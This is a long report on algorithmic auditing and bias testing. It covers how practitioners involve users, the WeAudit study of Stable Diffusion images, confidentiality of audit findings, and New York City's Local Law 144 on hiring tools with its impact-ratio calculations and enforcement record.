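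The practitioners involved users for reasons close to the survey respondents' ideas of a good audit. Eight had used fairness toolkits, which gave overall figures but could not show why an output offended somebody. Ten had tested products within their own teams but kept missing problems that nobody on the team had the background to notice. Five wanted quotations from users to persuade colleagues that a problem was worth fixing.

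Most of the practitioners had tried interviews, user studies or focus groups. Nine had also used crowdsourcing, in which many people do small tasks online, or built feedback features into a product.

One team was building a model to predict who would donate to its clients. After a senior director did a small study, speaking to past donors from minority backgrounds, the team realised that its database was "full of rich white people" and reframed the whole problem. Measuring accuracy on that database could not have revealed the donors it left out.

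Recruiting suitable people was hard. An American company with few Asian employees struggled to find Japanese and Korean users who could judge whether its labels for the sea between the two countries were offensive. Another team tried to decide which combinations of identities to include, and "the demographics just blew up into a billion different categories". The number of categories also multiplies when auditors calculate results for combined groups.

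The usual way of checking crowdsourced work also caused trouble. Companies often give the same item to several people and accept the majority's answer, which works well for labelling pictures of cats. Suppose instead that a sentence insults a group that makes up 5% of the crowd, that only members of the group recognise the insult, and that five randomly chosen people read it. The chance that at least one of them recognises it is

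1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

The chance that at least three of them do, so that the majority flags the sentence, is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

Somebody would notice the insult about one time in four, but a majority vote would catch it only about one time in 860. One engineer explained that a team would normally discard the answers of anyone who always disagreed with the others, although that person might be the one who had found the problem.

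Practitioners who got useful answers then had to convince their managers. All 12 said they needed clear numbers to do so. When one user-experience researcher offered "a complex story" instead of a percentage, a product manager called it "distracting and counterproductive". The researcher's data scientists wanted large-scale evidence before they would approve studies with new communities, but none existed because nobody had studied those communities.

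Companies also worried about publicity. One team had invited users to test a model, and some looked for the worst output they could get and posted it on social media instead of reporting it. Eight of the 12 practitioners said their companies would prioritize some users' complaints over others'. One said a complaint from researchers at a major institute would come before the same complaint from somebody at a community college.

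The participants were enthusiasts, all based in the United States and most at large companies. Three had taken up the work on their own initiative. Other product teams probably involved users less often and may have faced more resistance when they tried.

### WeAudit

The researchers behind *WeAudit*, three of whom had worked on the earlier interviews, built a system to address some of these problems. They first watched 11 people try to find harmful pictures made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, and interviewed seven industry practitioners. The users could often tell that something was wrong with a picture but struggled to explain what, so the system gives them several kinds of help:

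- It shows the results of two prompts side by side.
- It offers examples of problems that experts have found, with an explanation of each.
- It shows which topics other users have already covered.
- Its report form asks what the user saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what a better result would look like.

The main test involved 45 students at an American university. They each audited Stable Diffusion for 40 minutes and could then comment on one another's findings in a forum for three weeks. They wrote 164 reports, 74% of which compared the results of different prompts. One student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the pictures for "Pakistani people" until comparing them with those for "Indian people", which were of much better quality.

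Students who looked at more of the expert examples reported more problems for each prompt they tried (a correlation of 0.77). The examples may have helped, or keener students may have both looked at more examples and reported more problems. Several students who relied heavily on the examples submitted close variations on them.

The reports covered a narrower range of topics than the researchers had hoped. Of the labels students used to show which groups a problem affected, 37% were for race and 32% for gender. Some students chose neglected topics after seeing what others had covered, but a large imbalance remained. Asking users to audit does not by itself widen an audit beyond the categories professionals already favour.

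The researchers paid 84 other people to check the reports. On average, 80% of the checkers could see why a report's author found a picture harmful. In a few cases, the whole research team understood the harm but most of the checkers did not. The researchers suspect that the people who wrote those reports belonged to groups with few members among the checkers, which would be the majority-vote problem again.

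Several of the ten industry practitioners who reviewed the reports found them useful and paid special attention to findings that had surprised other users. One said such a finding showed how people might react if somebody posted it on Twitter. A company that sets priorities this way will fix embarrassing problems first, and these may not be the most harmful.

The study is good evidence that untrained users can produce reports that specialists understand. It had no comparison group, so it can't show that the system found more than an ordinary image generator would have. The practitioners imagined how they might use the reports, but the study did not test whether a company would change a product because of one. The researchers chose students partly to avoid burdening marginalised communities during an early trial, so it is unclear how well the system would work for the people most at risk.

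Fair pay is another unsolved problem. Students tried about five sets of prompts for every report they submitted, so a company that paid by the report would leave much of the work unpaid. But if it paid people for their time, some might only pretend to explore.

Other projects have recruited far more testers. Park and colleagues describe an event at the hacking conference DEF CON where more than 2,000 people attacked chatbots from Meta, Google, OpenAI and other companies. Their own system, which uses AI agents to assist the auditor, partly avoids the problem of relying on majority votes. When an auditor and an agent disagree about whether a reply is harmful, the company's staff see both judgements instead of a single verdict.

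### Why technical checks prevailed

Schiff and colleagues attribute the narrow focus of audits mainly to regulation. Auditors expected new laws to concentrate on technical risks, and clients asked for audits that would prepare them for those laws. This explanation fits what the interviewees said, but it is incomplete because the EU's AI Act and the risk management framework from the US agency NIST also call for public transparency and for experts from several disciplines. Companies preparing for these rules seem to have started with the parts that were easiest to test.

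Cost is part of the reason. Half of the people Costanza-Chock and colleagues interviewed named it as a barrier to auditing in general, and consulting affected people adds to the cost. Meredith Whittaker said that such consultation takes more than a town hall meeting, and often means "taking the train down there, and sitting with folks". By contrast, an auditor who already has the data can run a fairness toolkit in an afternoon.

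Clients also had little commercial reason to pay for consultation. One audit lead doubted that their technology company would consult affected communities if the result might cost it billions of dollars in business. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, reported a similar pattern in product development. They reviewed 56 guidance documents from public bodies and non-profits, which recommended involving outsiders to share power with them, anticipate risks and allow public scrutiny. They then surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten, and found that companies involved outsiders mainly to please customers or comply with rules.

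These practitioners may not have been auditors. The researchers recruited 99 of the 130 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and relied on screening questions to confirm that they worked on AI. But Kallina and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Groves and others, whose participants all favoured public participation but rarely saw it in practice, which they blamed on a lack of time and money.

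Five of the 12 practitioners whom Deng and colleagues interviewed stressed that people with different skills should work together to design the tasks for users, but in most of their teams, engineers with no training in research on human subjects designed them. Poor instructions can ruin such an exercise by leaving users unsure what to look for or by steering them towards what the team already suspects. Some teams did include researchers with the right skills, but those researchers still had to fight for approval and turn their findings into percentages.

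Auditors probably fell short of their own standards more because of client demand than because of training or law, since the client sets both the scope and the budget. Legal worries explain some of the missing measurements, particularly for combined groups, but no law prevented a hired auditor from interviewing a few rejected applicants.

The same obstacles have lasted into the mid-2020s. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of industry practitioners published up to August 2025. It found that awareness of responsible AI had grown, the work had become more professional, and teams had begun to involve users and other outsiders. But practitioners still lacked training and support from their organisations, and often had difficulty involving outsiders. Most of the studies relied on interviews, and only three used contextual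 inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people as they work. The studies are therefore much better evidence of what practitioners say about their work than of what they do.

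## What became of an audit's findings?

The findings of most paid audits went only to the client. In the survey for *Who Audits the Auditors?*, 82% of respondents wanted the law to require companies to disclose audit results. But when Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, only seven linked to any documentation and four to results.

The two figures are not quite comparable. The 82% appears to describe all 152 respondents, not only the auditors, and the respondents disagreed about how much companies should disclose. About 42% wanted the full code, methods and results, and 39% wanted only the key metrics. The survey was anonymous, and linking to a published report would have revealed an auditor's identity, so some of the other 39 auditors may have published results without saying so.

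Several auditors said that confidentiality agreements with clients prevented them from sharing anything. These agreements often cover the audit's findings as well as the client's code and data. An auditor who wants to publish must negotiate that right before the work starts, as the pymetrics auditors did. This was rare. "I can't demand [disclosure]", said Cathy O'Neil of ORCAA, because clients "simply won't hire me". A client who dislikes one auditor's terms can hire another, so no auditor can easily change the custom alone. Costanza-Chock and colleagues argue that a legal duty to disclose would solve this, since clients could no longer demand complete secrecy from any auditor.

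Third-party auditors had no client to forbid publication, and the journalists among them had to publish for their work to achieve much. Half of the third-party auditors, at most five people, said they always disclosed their results. A hired auditor's report seldom gets a hostile reading, but one journalist sends the audited company all the data and code because the company has "a really big incentive to find something wrong", and correcting any mistake makes the findings stronger.

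Publishing does not seem to have hurt auditors' reputations. Everyone whom more than one respondent named as "best in class" had published at least one audit. That includes O'Neil, whom nine people named, although readers had to sign a legal agreement to see her firm's report on HireVue. This is only weak evidence that publishing builds trust, because people can hardly recommend an auditor whose work they have never heard of.

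Published reports were also hard to compare. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that there were still no established standards for reporting an audit's context, and that reports particularly neglected the integrity of the audit process. It proposed a checklist for auditors to publish with their results.

### Recommendations without deadlines

Most auditors in the survey (80%) had recommended changes to an AI system that nobody made. This doesn't mean that companies ignored 80% of recommendations, because one refusal in a whole career is enough to put an auditor in this group. Suppose that every auditor had made 20 recommendations and that companies adopted each with a probability of 92%, independently of the others. The share of auditors with at least one refusal would be

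1 − 0.92²⁰ ≈ 0.81

The survey result is therefore consistent with companies following nearly all of the advice they get, or none of it.

A question about unmet needs gives better evidence, because it asked what auditors lacked.

| What auditors needed but lacked | Auditors, out of 43 |
|---|---|
| A commitment from the auditee to fix problems within a set time | 28 (65%) |
| Power to require specific changes before deployment | 23 (53%) |
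| Power to require changes to engineering practices | 22 (51%) |
| Reports of harm after deployment | 18 (42%) |
| The system's outputs or decisions | 17 (40%) |
| Ability to publish a report | 16 (37%) |
| Ability to create an internal report | 16 (37%) |
| Contact with people who encounter the system | 15 (35%) |
| The system's technical inputs | 15 (35%) |
| Contact with the people who built or deployed it | 10 (23%) |

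More auditors lacked influence over what happened after the audit (28, or 65%, with a 95% confidence interval of 50% to 78%) than lacked any kind of access. Third-party auditors would not expect a commitment from a company they had investigated uninvited, but at least 17 of the 28 were not third-party auditors.

Internal auditors in other fields usually have such a commitment. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes how they report their findings to management and the board, follow up on the remedies, and ask for evidence that staff have dealt with each finding. The paper's sample finding includes a due date. A financial auditor can't order a company to rewrite its accounts either, but can refuse to approve them in a report that shareholders will read. An AI auditor who was bound by a confidentiality agreement, and whose findings came with no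 deadline, could only try to persuade the company to act on them.

### Why advice stalled inside companies

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) cite the 80% figure in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* and try to explain it. They interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former technology company staff whose job was to bring ethics into product development. Few were auditors in the strict sense, but like first-party auditors, they could recommend changes and rarely had the authority to require them.

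Ethics staff found their colleagues mostly friendly, but ran into difficulty when a recommendation threatened a launch date. Product managers controlled the time and money, and they often consulted the ethics staff only after engineers had trained the model, when any major change meant a delay. A former ethics worker said that no vice-president wanted to defend a team that was holding up somebody else's product.

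Performance targets made this worse. Companies judged teams on measures such as revenue or monthly users, and ethics staff had to express their concerns in similar terms. A doctoral student who had interned at a company that depended on user engagement said his team needed proof that the company would lose more money by ignoring harmful activity than by restraining it. He never saw evidence that strong. When another worker recommended fairness toolkits, engineers asked what score they had to reach, and he often had no answer.

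Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on. One intern had three bosses in three months. Some people felt that raising problems put their careers at risk, and one left his company because he expected to become its whistleblower and have no protection.

Some approaches did work. Ethics staff had more success when they joined a project at the design stage. One staff member avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told product teams, "I'm here to help you make a better product". This is sensible when making a product fairer also makes it better, as with fixing a speech recogniser that fails for some accents, but it gives a team no reason to accept a change that would reduce sales. A few companies more formally required an impact assessment, which sent sensitive products to a committee for approval.

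Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many refused, some because of nondisclosure agreements. People with complaints may have been more willing to talk. The researchers also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies whether they had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Six replied, and only one had. Six replies from the researchers' own contacts can't establish how common this was, but advice can't change a product if its manager doesn't know the advisers exist. Hired auditors probably had even less influence, since many left after delivering the report.

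### How auditors judged success

Schiff and colleagues asked auditors how they measured the success of an audit, and many had no specific measure. Some found the question intriguing because they had never thought about it explicitly. Those who used numbers mostly cited smaller differences between groups or better accuracy, and occasionally business figures such as revenue or customer retention. Others considered an audit successful if they had delivered what the contract specified.

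These measures can conflict. An auditor who finds serious discrimination and reports it clearly has fulfilled the contract, even if the client changes nothing. One Spanish auditor rejected that standard, saying that "success starts when the recommendations are being implemented and applied". An auditor who uses her standard has to return and check what the client changed, and a client who wants only a report has no reason to pay for that.

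Publishing the results seldom counted as part of a successful audit. Schiff and colleagues describe external reporting as mostly hypothetical and outside the auditors' control. One consultant suggested that a client could edit the internal report into a version for its website, as a "sweetener for regulators". Readers of that version would not know what the client had cut.

*AI auditing* (2024) looked for changes that followed audits by different kinds of auditor and found that, among those it examined, journalists had the most visible effects. Investigations by ProPublica and The Markup contributed to a legal settlement that required Facebook to stop using one of its advertising tools for housing, and to the end of a liver-allocation algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients. Foxglove, a non-profit law firm, helped to overturn an algorithm that graded British school-leavers. The effects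 of audits by three consultancies (ORCAA, Eticas and BABL AI) were mostly unclear.

This comparison favours people who publish their findings. Newsrooms publicise the reforms that follow their stories, but a consultant who persuaded a client to withdraw a biased model may have agreed never to mention it. The study relied on public documents and on a few prominent organisations of each kind, so it is good evidence that outsiders could force changes but poor evidence that hired auditors did not. It also concludes that audits had more effect when they named a specific target and made specific demands, which a confidential report can also do.

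### Why companies avoided audits

The surveyed auditors ranked companies' unwillingness to be audited and the cost of an audit as their two biggest barriers. The auditor's fee is only part of that cost. AstraZeneca's fairly light audit took about 2,000 hours of work, and a company that finds a problem may then have to rebuild a product. O'Neil said of companies that "it's expensive to put constraints of fairness onto their algorithms".

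Lawyers often also objected that knowing about a problem could create liability. An audit lead at a social media company described the reasoning as "we're going to find a problem, then we're gonna have to fix it". Meredith Whittaker said that lawyers blocked internal audits to preserve "plausible deniability around harm".

The fear was partly justified. If rejected applicants sue, their lawyers may be able to obtain an audit report, and a company that knew about a gap and left it alone looks worse than one that never measured it. But American law on disparate impact doesn't require intent, so a company can lose such a case even if nobody there calculated an impact ratio. Avoiding an audit means there is less evidence against the company, but the discrimination may continue and the number of possible claimants may grow.

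Some companies dealt with this risk by having lawyers do the audit. Luminos.Law, an American firm that audits models, marketed much of its work as "privileged and confidential". Legal privilege lets a client withhold certain communications with its lawyers from an opponent in court. This protection may have persuaded cautious companies to test their models, but it also made the results even less likely to reach the public.

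Companies that agreed to audits were mostly concerned about regulation or their reputation, according to Schiff and colleagues. Neither was a very strong motive in 2022. One American auditor predicted that companies would "not feel the heat for several years" from new laws, and another asked why nobody had set aside budgets for AI ethics. In the 2021 survey, 89% of respondents agreed that companies do not act on ethical problems with AI unless they face public pressure. If they were right, public pressure was the main reason companies acted, and confidential audits did not create it.

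### How much should become public?

There are good reasons to keep some findings private. A detailed report on a fraud-detection model could teach fraudsters how to evade it, and competitors could copy a company's methods. Companies might also commission fewer voluntary audits if they had to publish them all. Organisations have long kept audits of their business ethics private because those audits are meant to improve employees' conduct, not to inform outsiders.

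Publication does not always improve behaviour either. Raji and colleagues found mixed evidence from other industries. One study found that food businesses complied better with safety rules when inspectors had to publish their results, but other studies of similar schemes found no benefit. Restaurant grades in ten places were inflated and inconsistent, and grading took inspectors' time away from more serious hazards.

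Secrecy also harms people, largely those who had no say in the contract. A rejected applicant can't challenge a biased model if only its owner has seen the evidence, and other experts can't check the auditor's work. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of confidential audits conducted by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, which found that secrecy kept outsiders from verifying the audits and limited how much the audits could improve conditions at the companies audited.

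American financial regulation offers a compromise. The board that oversees audit firms keeps certain defects it finds in a firm's work private if the firm fixes them within 12 months. A similar rule for AI audits would give auditors a deadline with a consequence, which 28 of the 43 lacked. The pymetrics contract included a smaller version, with a 30-day period. But people whom a faulty system rejects during the private period may never learn about the fault.

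Raji and colleagues also propose a register of all audit reports, with summaries available to the public or to approved readers. This would prevent companies from publishing only their good results. Somebody would still have to decide what to leave out of the summaries. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) warns that companies can claim trade secrecy while outsiders have very little ability to check whether the claim has any legal basis.

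Recent proposals for auditing advanced AI mostly favour giving different readers different levels of detail. Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its scope, conclusions, reasoning and recommended remedies, and the unredacted version to let another auditor reproduce the key steps. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) would give the full report to the company and an oversight body. For each serious deficiency, the auditor would state what evidence would show that the company had fixed it. The company could then correct the problem or dispute the finding before a panel of experts. These are still proposals, but they cover what happens after the report, for which many auditors in 2021 had no agreed procedure.

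### Could company documents fill the gap?

Outsiders who can't see an audit can sometimes read what a company publishes about its own models. For *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?* (2024), Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova asked 19 people from law, government and civil society whether such documents helped them. In an hour-long session in 2023, each participant described an ideal document, then commented on a real one while looking through it. The choices included Google's model cards, Microsoft's Transparency Notes and Meta's System Cards.

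Participants valued the documents but did not think they were enough for outside oversight. They wanted to know how people used a model and whom it could hurt, but the documents focused on its data and accuracy. One researcher said of a facial recognition model that "a more accurate Big Brother isn't safer or better". Another noticed that Meta's document on the Instagram feed gave only some of the rules for choosing posts, and suspected that the company had disclosed only harmless rules.

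They also worried that companies would publish documents about their best models and keep quiet about the risky ones, where outside scrutiny would help most, because company lawyers would not want to admit that the company knew about a harm. The same concern discouraged audits. Admitting a product's limitations might not change anything either. A lawyer who read about a Microsoft product that claims to detect sentiment in text thought its stated limitations were too serious just to list, but Microsoft was still selling it. Others felt that the Transparency Notes shifted responsibility for harm from Microsoft to its customers.

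Participants asked for information that an auditor with good access could collect, such as who had defined the problem the model was meant to solve, what staff had to achieve to be promoted, and how much the company paid its data labellers. Some wanted to see documents before models were finished, while their objections could still affect the design.

Sixteen of the 19 participants were in the United States, and only six worked in law or regulation. Kawakami and colleagues did the study at Microsoft, and some people refused to take part because a technology company was funding it. The researchers therefore suspect that their sample was more sympathetic to the industry than the field as a whole, which makes the criticism more convincing. The participants commented on sample documents but did not use them in a real investigation, so the study can't show how often such documents have helped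 a regulator or campaign group find a fault.

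## What happened when a law prescribed the audit?

Nearly everyone who answered the 2021 survey wanted AI audits to be mandatory, and New York City was the first place to require them for commercial software. The City Council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, after two rounds of public comment and several delays. An employer in the city may now use certain hiring and promotion software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results.

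### Who needs an audit, and from whom

The duty falls on the employer or employment agency that uses the software. Vendors have no such duty, mainly because most of them are outside the city's jurisdiction. An employer may rely on an audit that pools data from several of a vendor's customers, but an employer that has already used the software must contribute its own data.

Whether the law covers a tool depends partly on how the employer uses it. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the tool must use machine learning or a similar technique to produce a simple output, such as a score or a recommendation. The employer must also rely on that output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers buy the same résumé-scoring tool. One gives the score 60% of the weight and an interview 40%, while the other does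 the reverse. Only the first needs an audit, and an applicant couldn't tell the two employers apart.

An auditor does not count as independent if they helped develop, distribute or use the tool, or if they have a job with the employer or vendor or a significant financial interest in either. The employer or vendor can still choose and pay the auditor, so most of these audits are second-party audits.

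### Calculating the ratio for decisions

The auditor must compare men with women, seven racial and ethnic groups with one another, and the 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. The last comparison, an intersectional analysis, had been optional before the law.

If the tool selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates the usual impact ratios from the groups' selection rates. In DCWP's worked example, an invented tool selects 75 of 164 Black women (45.7%) and 215 of 412 white men (52.2%), the highest rate of any combined group. The impact ratio for Black women is 0.88. The tool also selects seven of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more of them would have raised the ratio to 0.90. An auditor may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as these 17 women do, but must explain why and still publish the group's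 numbers.

The example contains a mistake. In one row, the tool selected 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants, or 50%. In the rows that split Hispanic applicants by sex, it selected 90 of 205 men and 82 of 190 women, which adds up to 172 of 395, or 43.5%. Applicants of unknown sex can't explain the difference, because there are 32 extra selections but only 13 extra applicants. At 43.5%, the ratio for Hispanic applicants would be 0.84 instead of 0.97.

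### Calculating the ratio for scores

Many tools score each applicant and leave the employer to choose the cutoff. For these tools, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of its members who score above the median for all applicants. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest group's rate.

Suppose that six men and six women apply for a job.

| Group | Scores | Above the median | Scoring rate | Impact ratio |
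|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 95, 91, 88, 54, 50, 46 | 3 of 6 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Women | 78, 74, 70, 58, 52, 43 | 3 of 6 | 50% | 1.00 |

The two middle scores are 70 and 58, so the median is 64. Half of each group scores above it, so the tool gets a perfect ratio. But if the employer interviews only the three applicants with the highest scores, all three are men, and the ratio for women at that stage is zero. The legal calculation does not show this because it compares the groups only at the median, which may be far from the employer's actual cut-off.

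### What the law requires and what it leaves out

The employer must post the audit's date and a summary of its results on the jobs section of its website. The summary includes the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and ratios, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. The employer must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, if one is available, but Local Law 144 does not require the employer to offer one.

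The law sets no minimum ratio. In another of DCWP's invented examples, software scores applicants for "culture fit". 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, so the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. An employer with these results could publish them and keep using the software without breaking Local Law 144, although it might well be breaking discrimination law.

The required calculations don't cover age or disability. The auditor doesn't have to read the code, check whether the scores predict job performance or examine how the employer oversees the tool. Employers don't have to send their reports to the city, which keeps no public register of them.

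The law relies on publicity instead. Its supporters expected applicants to avoid employers with biased tools, and employers to press vendors for better ones.

### What auditors did

Between July and December 2023, Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts who worked with the law (*Auditing Work*, 2024). They had sent 42 invitations, many to people in their own networks. Some of the researchers had taken part with civil society groups in the public consultation on the law, so they were not neutral about it.

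Interviewees disagreed about what an auditor should do. Some prepared clients' data for an audit, some did the calculations and wrote the report, some advised clients on how to fix problems, and others certified that an audit had been done properly. Two rejected the title of auditor because they thought auditors should never give advice. Another said working closely with clients on their data improved the audit. A few early audits came from another department of the same employer, which regarded that department as independent, although DCWP's rule excludes the employer's own staff.

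Getting the data was often the hardest part. The employer was legally responsible for the audit, but the vendor usually held the data, and confidentiality agreements between them could prevent the auditor from seeing it. One auditor described being "kind of aggressive with the vendor" to get it. The formula was fixed, but auditors had little guidance on which records to include, so an auditor or client could still manipulate the results by choosing the data. The same auditor said that someone acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

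Some clients had never recorded applicants' sex or ethnicity, and one client's staff believed that this made bias impossible. Interviewees said that auditors often guessed these details from people's names, which Groves and colleagues say the rules prohibit. One client assumed that half its applicants were women because about half of the US population is female. Any ratio calculated from that assumption is worthless, because the employer still doesn't know how many of the applicants it selected were women.

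The interviews also give some evidence of benefits. One auditor compared clients' reactions to "the stages of grief", because they first insisted that they must have supplied the wrong data, then despaired, and eventually accepted the results. Another said that having to document their systems made staff feel entitled to a say in how the company used AI. These are auditors' opinions of their own work, and several auditors also sold the same clients further advice, which two described as more lucrative than the audits.

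### Why so few reports appeared

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues tested whether applicants could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for reports and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the search had missed.

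| Employers | Number checked | Audit reports | Notices to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| With no open jobs in the city | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. Students often ran out of time after clicking through 17 or more pages, and they had trouble telling bias audits from diversity statements and privacy notices. The sample was mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

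It would be easy to conclude that about 95% of employers broke the law, but the study can't show that. Only employers with a covered tool need a report, and nobody knows how many of them there are:

compliance rate = employers that published a report / employers with a covered tool

If 10% of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city (about 27) used a covered tool, the 14 reports would mean that about half of those 27 had complied. If 50% used one, about 10% of them would have complied. Wright and colleagues call this problem "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer has broken the law.

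An employer without a visible report may not use such software, or may have decided that its software falls outside the law's definition. It may also be unaware of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have put the report somewhere hard to find. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. One company had no report to publish because the law had led it to stop using automated tools for jobs in New York City, though it still used them elsewhere.

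There is better evidence that some employers hid their results. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients with covered tools had paid for an audit and then refused to post it. Employers had a financial reason to do this. The fine is between $500 and $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation lasting a year would cost at most $547,500. A published ratio below 0.8 could help rejected applicants or the EEOC bring a discrimination case, which might cost much more.

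The published results fit this explanation. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, although auditors in the interviews thought that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, failed the four-fifths rule. One employer had removed a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups before the search began. It may have removed the report because it had stopped using such tools in the city, but it did not reply to the researchers.

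### What the published audits contained

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every report they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Two of the six authors worked for the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group that has pressed for stronger audits. The team found 44 reports, containing 116 separate audits by 11 auditors. Employers sometimes replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address, so the researchers had to save copies as they went. They could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although an employer that keeps using a tool needs a new audit every year.

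About 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This seems to contradict the nine out of 386, but the two figures count different things. An audit can contain 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race and 14 for combined groups), and one low ratio is enough to put it among the 53%. If 2.3% of all ratios were low, as in the earlier study, and they occurred independently, the share of audits with at least one would be

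1 − 0.977²³ ≈ 0.41

All of the low ratios involved race, alone or combined with sex, so an audit limited to sex would have missed them.

Missing information was a bigger problem than low ratios. In 83% of the audits, the employer did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several these people outnumbered everyone else. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If *s* of a group's *a* known applicants were selected, and *x* applicants are of unknown race, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere in the range

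*s* / (*a* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*)

DCWP's first example shows how wide this range can be. The tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.84, but the example also includes 250 applicants of unknown race or sex. If all 250 were Black and the tool had rejected them, the ratio would be 0.51. If it had selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27. By this method, the true values of 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8.

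The researchers acknowledge that this is an extreme assumption. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the rest, the share fell to 28%. They recommend that auditors also report how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected, which the employer should be able to find out. In the example, if the tool had selected 120 of the 250, the possible range for Black applicants would narrow to between 0.63 and 1.10.

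The data had other weaknesses. Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, and 16% used test data, which the rule allows when there are too few real records. One auditor produced the test scores with a random number generator. Random scores are the same on average for every group, so they cannot be used to measure how the tool treats anyone. In another report, the test data gave exactly the same selection rate for every group.

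Pooled data made it hard to learn about any one employer. JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies posted reports about HireVue's tools that seemed to include results from the same analyses. The rule permits employers to share data, but a JetBlue applicant could not tell how much of it came from JetBlue. In some tables, as in DCWP's example, the selection rates also did not match the numbers of applicants beside them.

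Some companies claimed much more than this evidence could support. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". One auditor declared that tools had passed even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool. The law made audit washing easier in one respect, because an employer could truthfully say that it had met the city's audit requirement.

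### Enforcement

DCWP mostly waited for complaints. In a December 2025 audit covering July 2023 to June 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the agency's enforcement of the law "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by calling the city's 311 helpline. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

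DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and how the employer had posted the results. Some companies may have had more than one. DCWP had not used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office. It had taken the 32 names from lists of published audits compiled at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so its review could not have caught an employer that published nothing.

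In its response, DCWP said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better reviews of audits and more use of technical experts. But it declined to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller had found. Employers that kept their audits secret therefore still faced little risk of enforcement unless somebody complained. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which conducts audits under the law and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but their account of the main findings agrees with DLA Piper's.

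The agency has since gained money, staff and a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) warns companies that algorithmic decisions are among his priorities and advises them to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that in autumn 2026 Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws on AI. New York City Council's *To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144 when they published in 2025, and it isn't clear whether the new resources have led to any penalties.

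### Was a narrow measure a mistake?

The case for the impact ratio is mostly practical. DCWP based the calculation on the EEOC's guidelines, which employers' lawyers already knew. Auditors can calculate the ratio without deciding who was truly qualified. Several of the auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed thought a compulsory standard measure was important. Using the same measure also allowed Gerchick and colleagues to combine 116 audits into one dataset, which they could hardly have done with interview-based reports like ORCAA's. One auditor defended the law as a "first pancake", arguing that first attempts are always pretty awful but make later ones better.

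Some critics thought impact ratios could indicate bias where there was none. One commenter in DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* objected that an audit based only on these ratios equates bias with differences between groups. A typing test could have a low ratio because one group of applicants had less typing experience, even if it measured everyone's typing accurately. A low ratio is therefore better treated as a reason to investigate than as proof of bias. Local Law 144 doesn't penalize a low ratio, but it doesn't require anyone to investigate one either.

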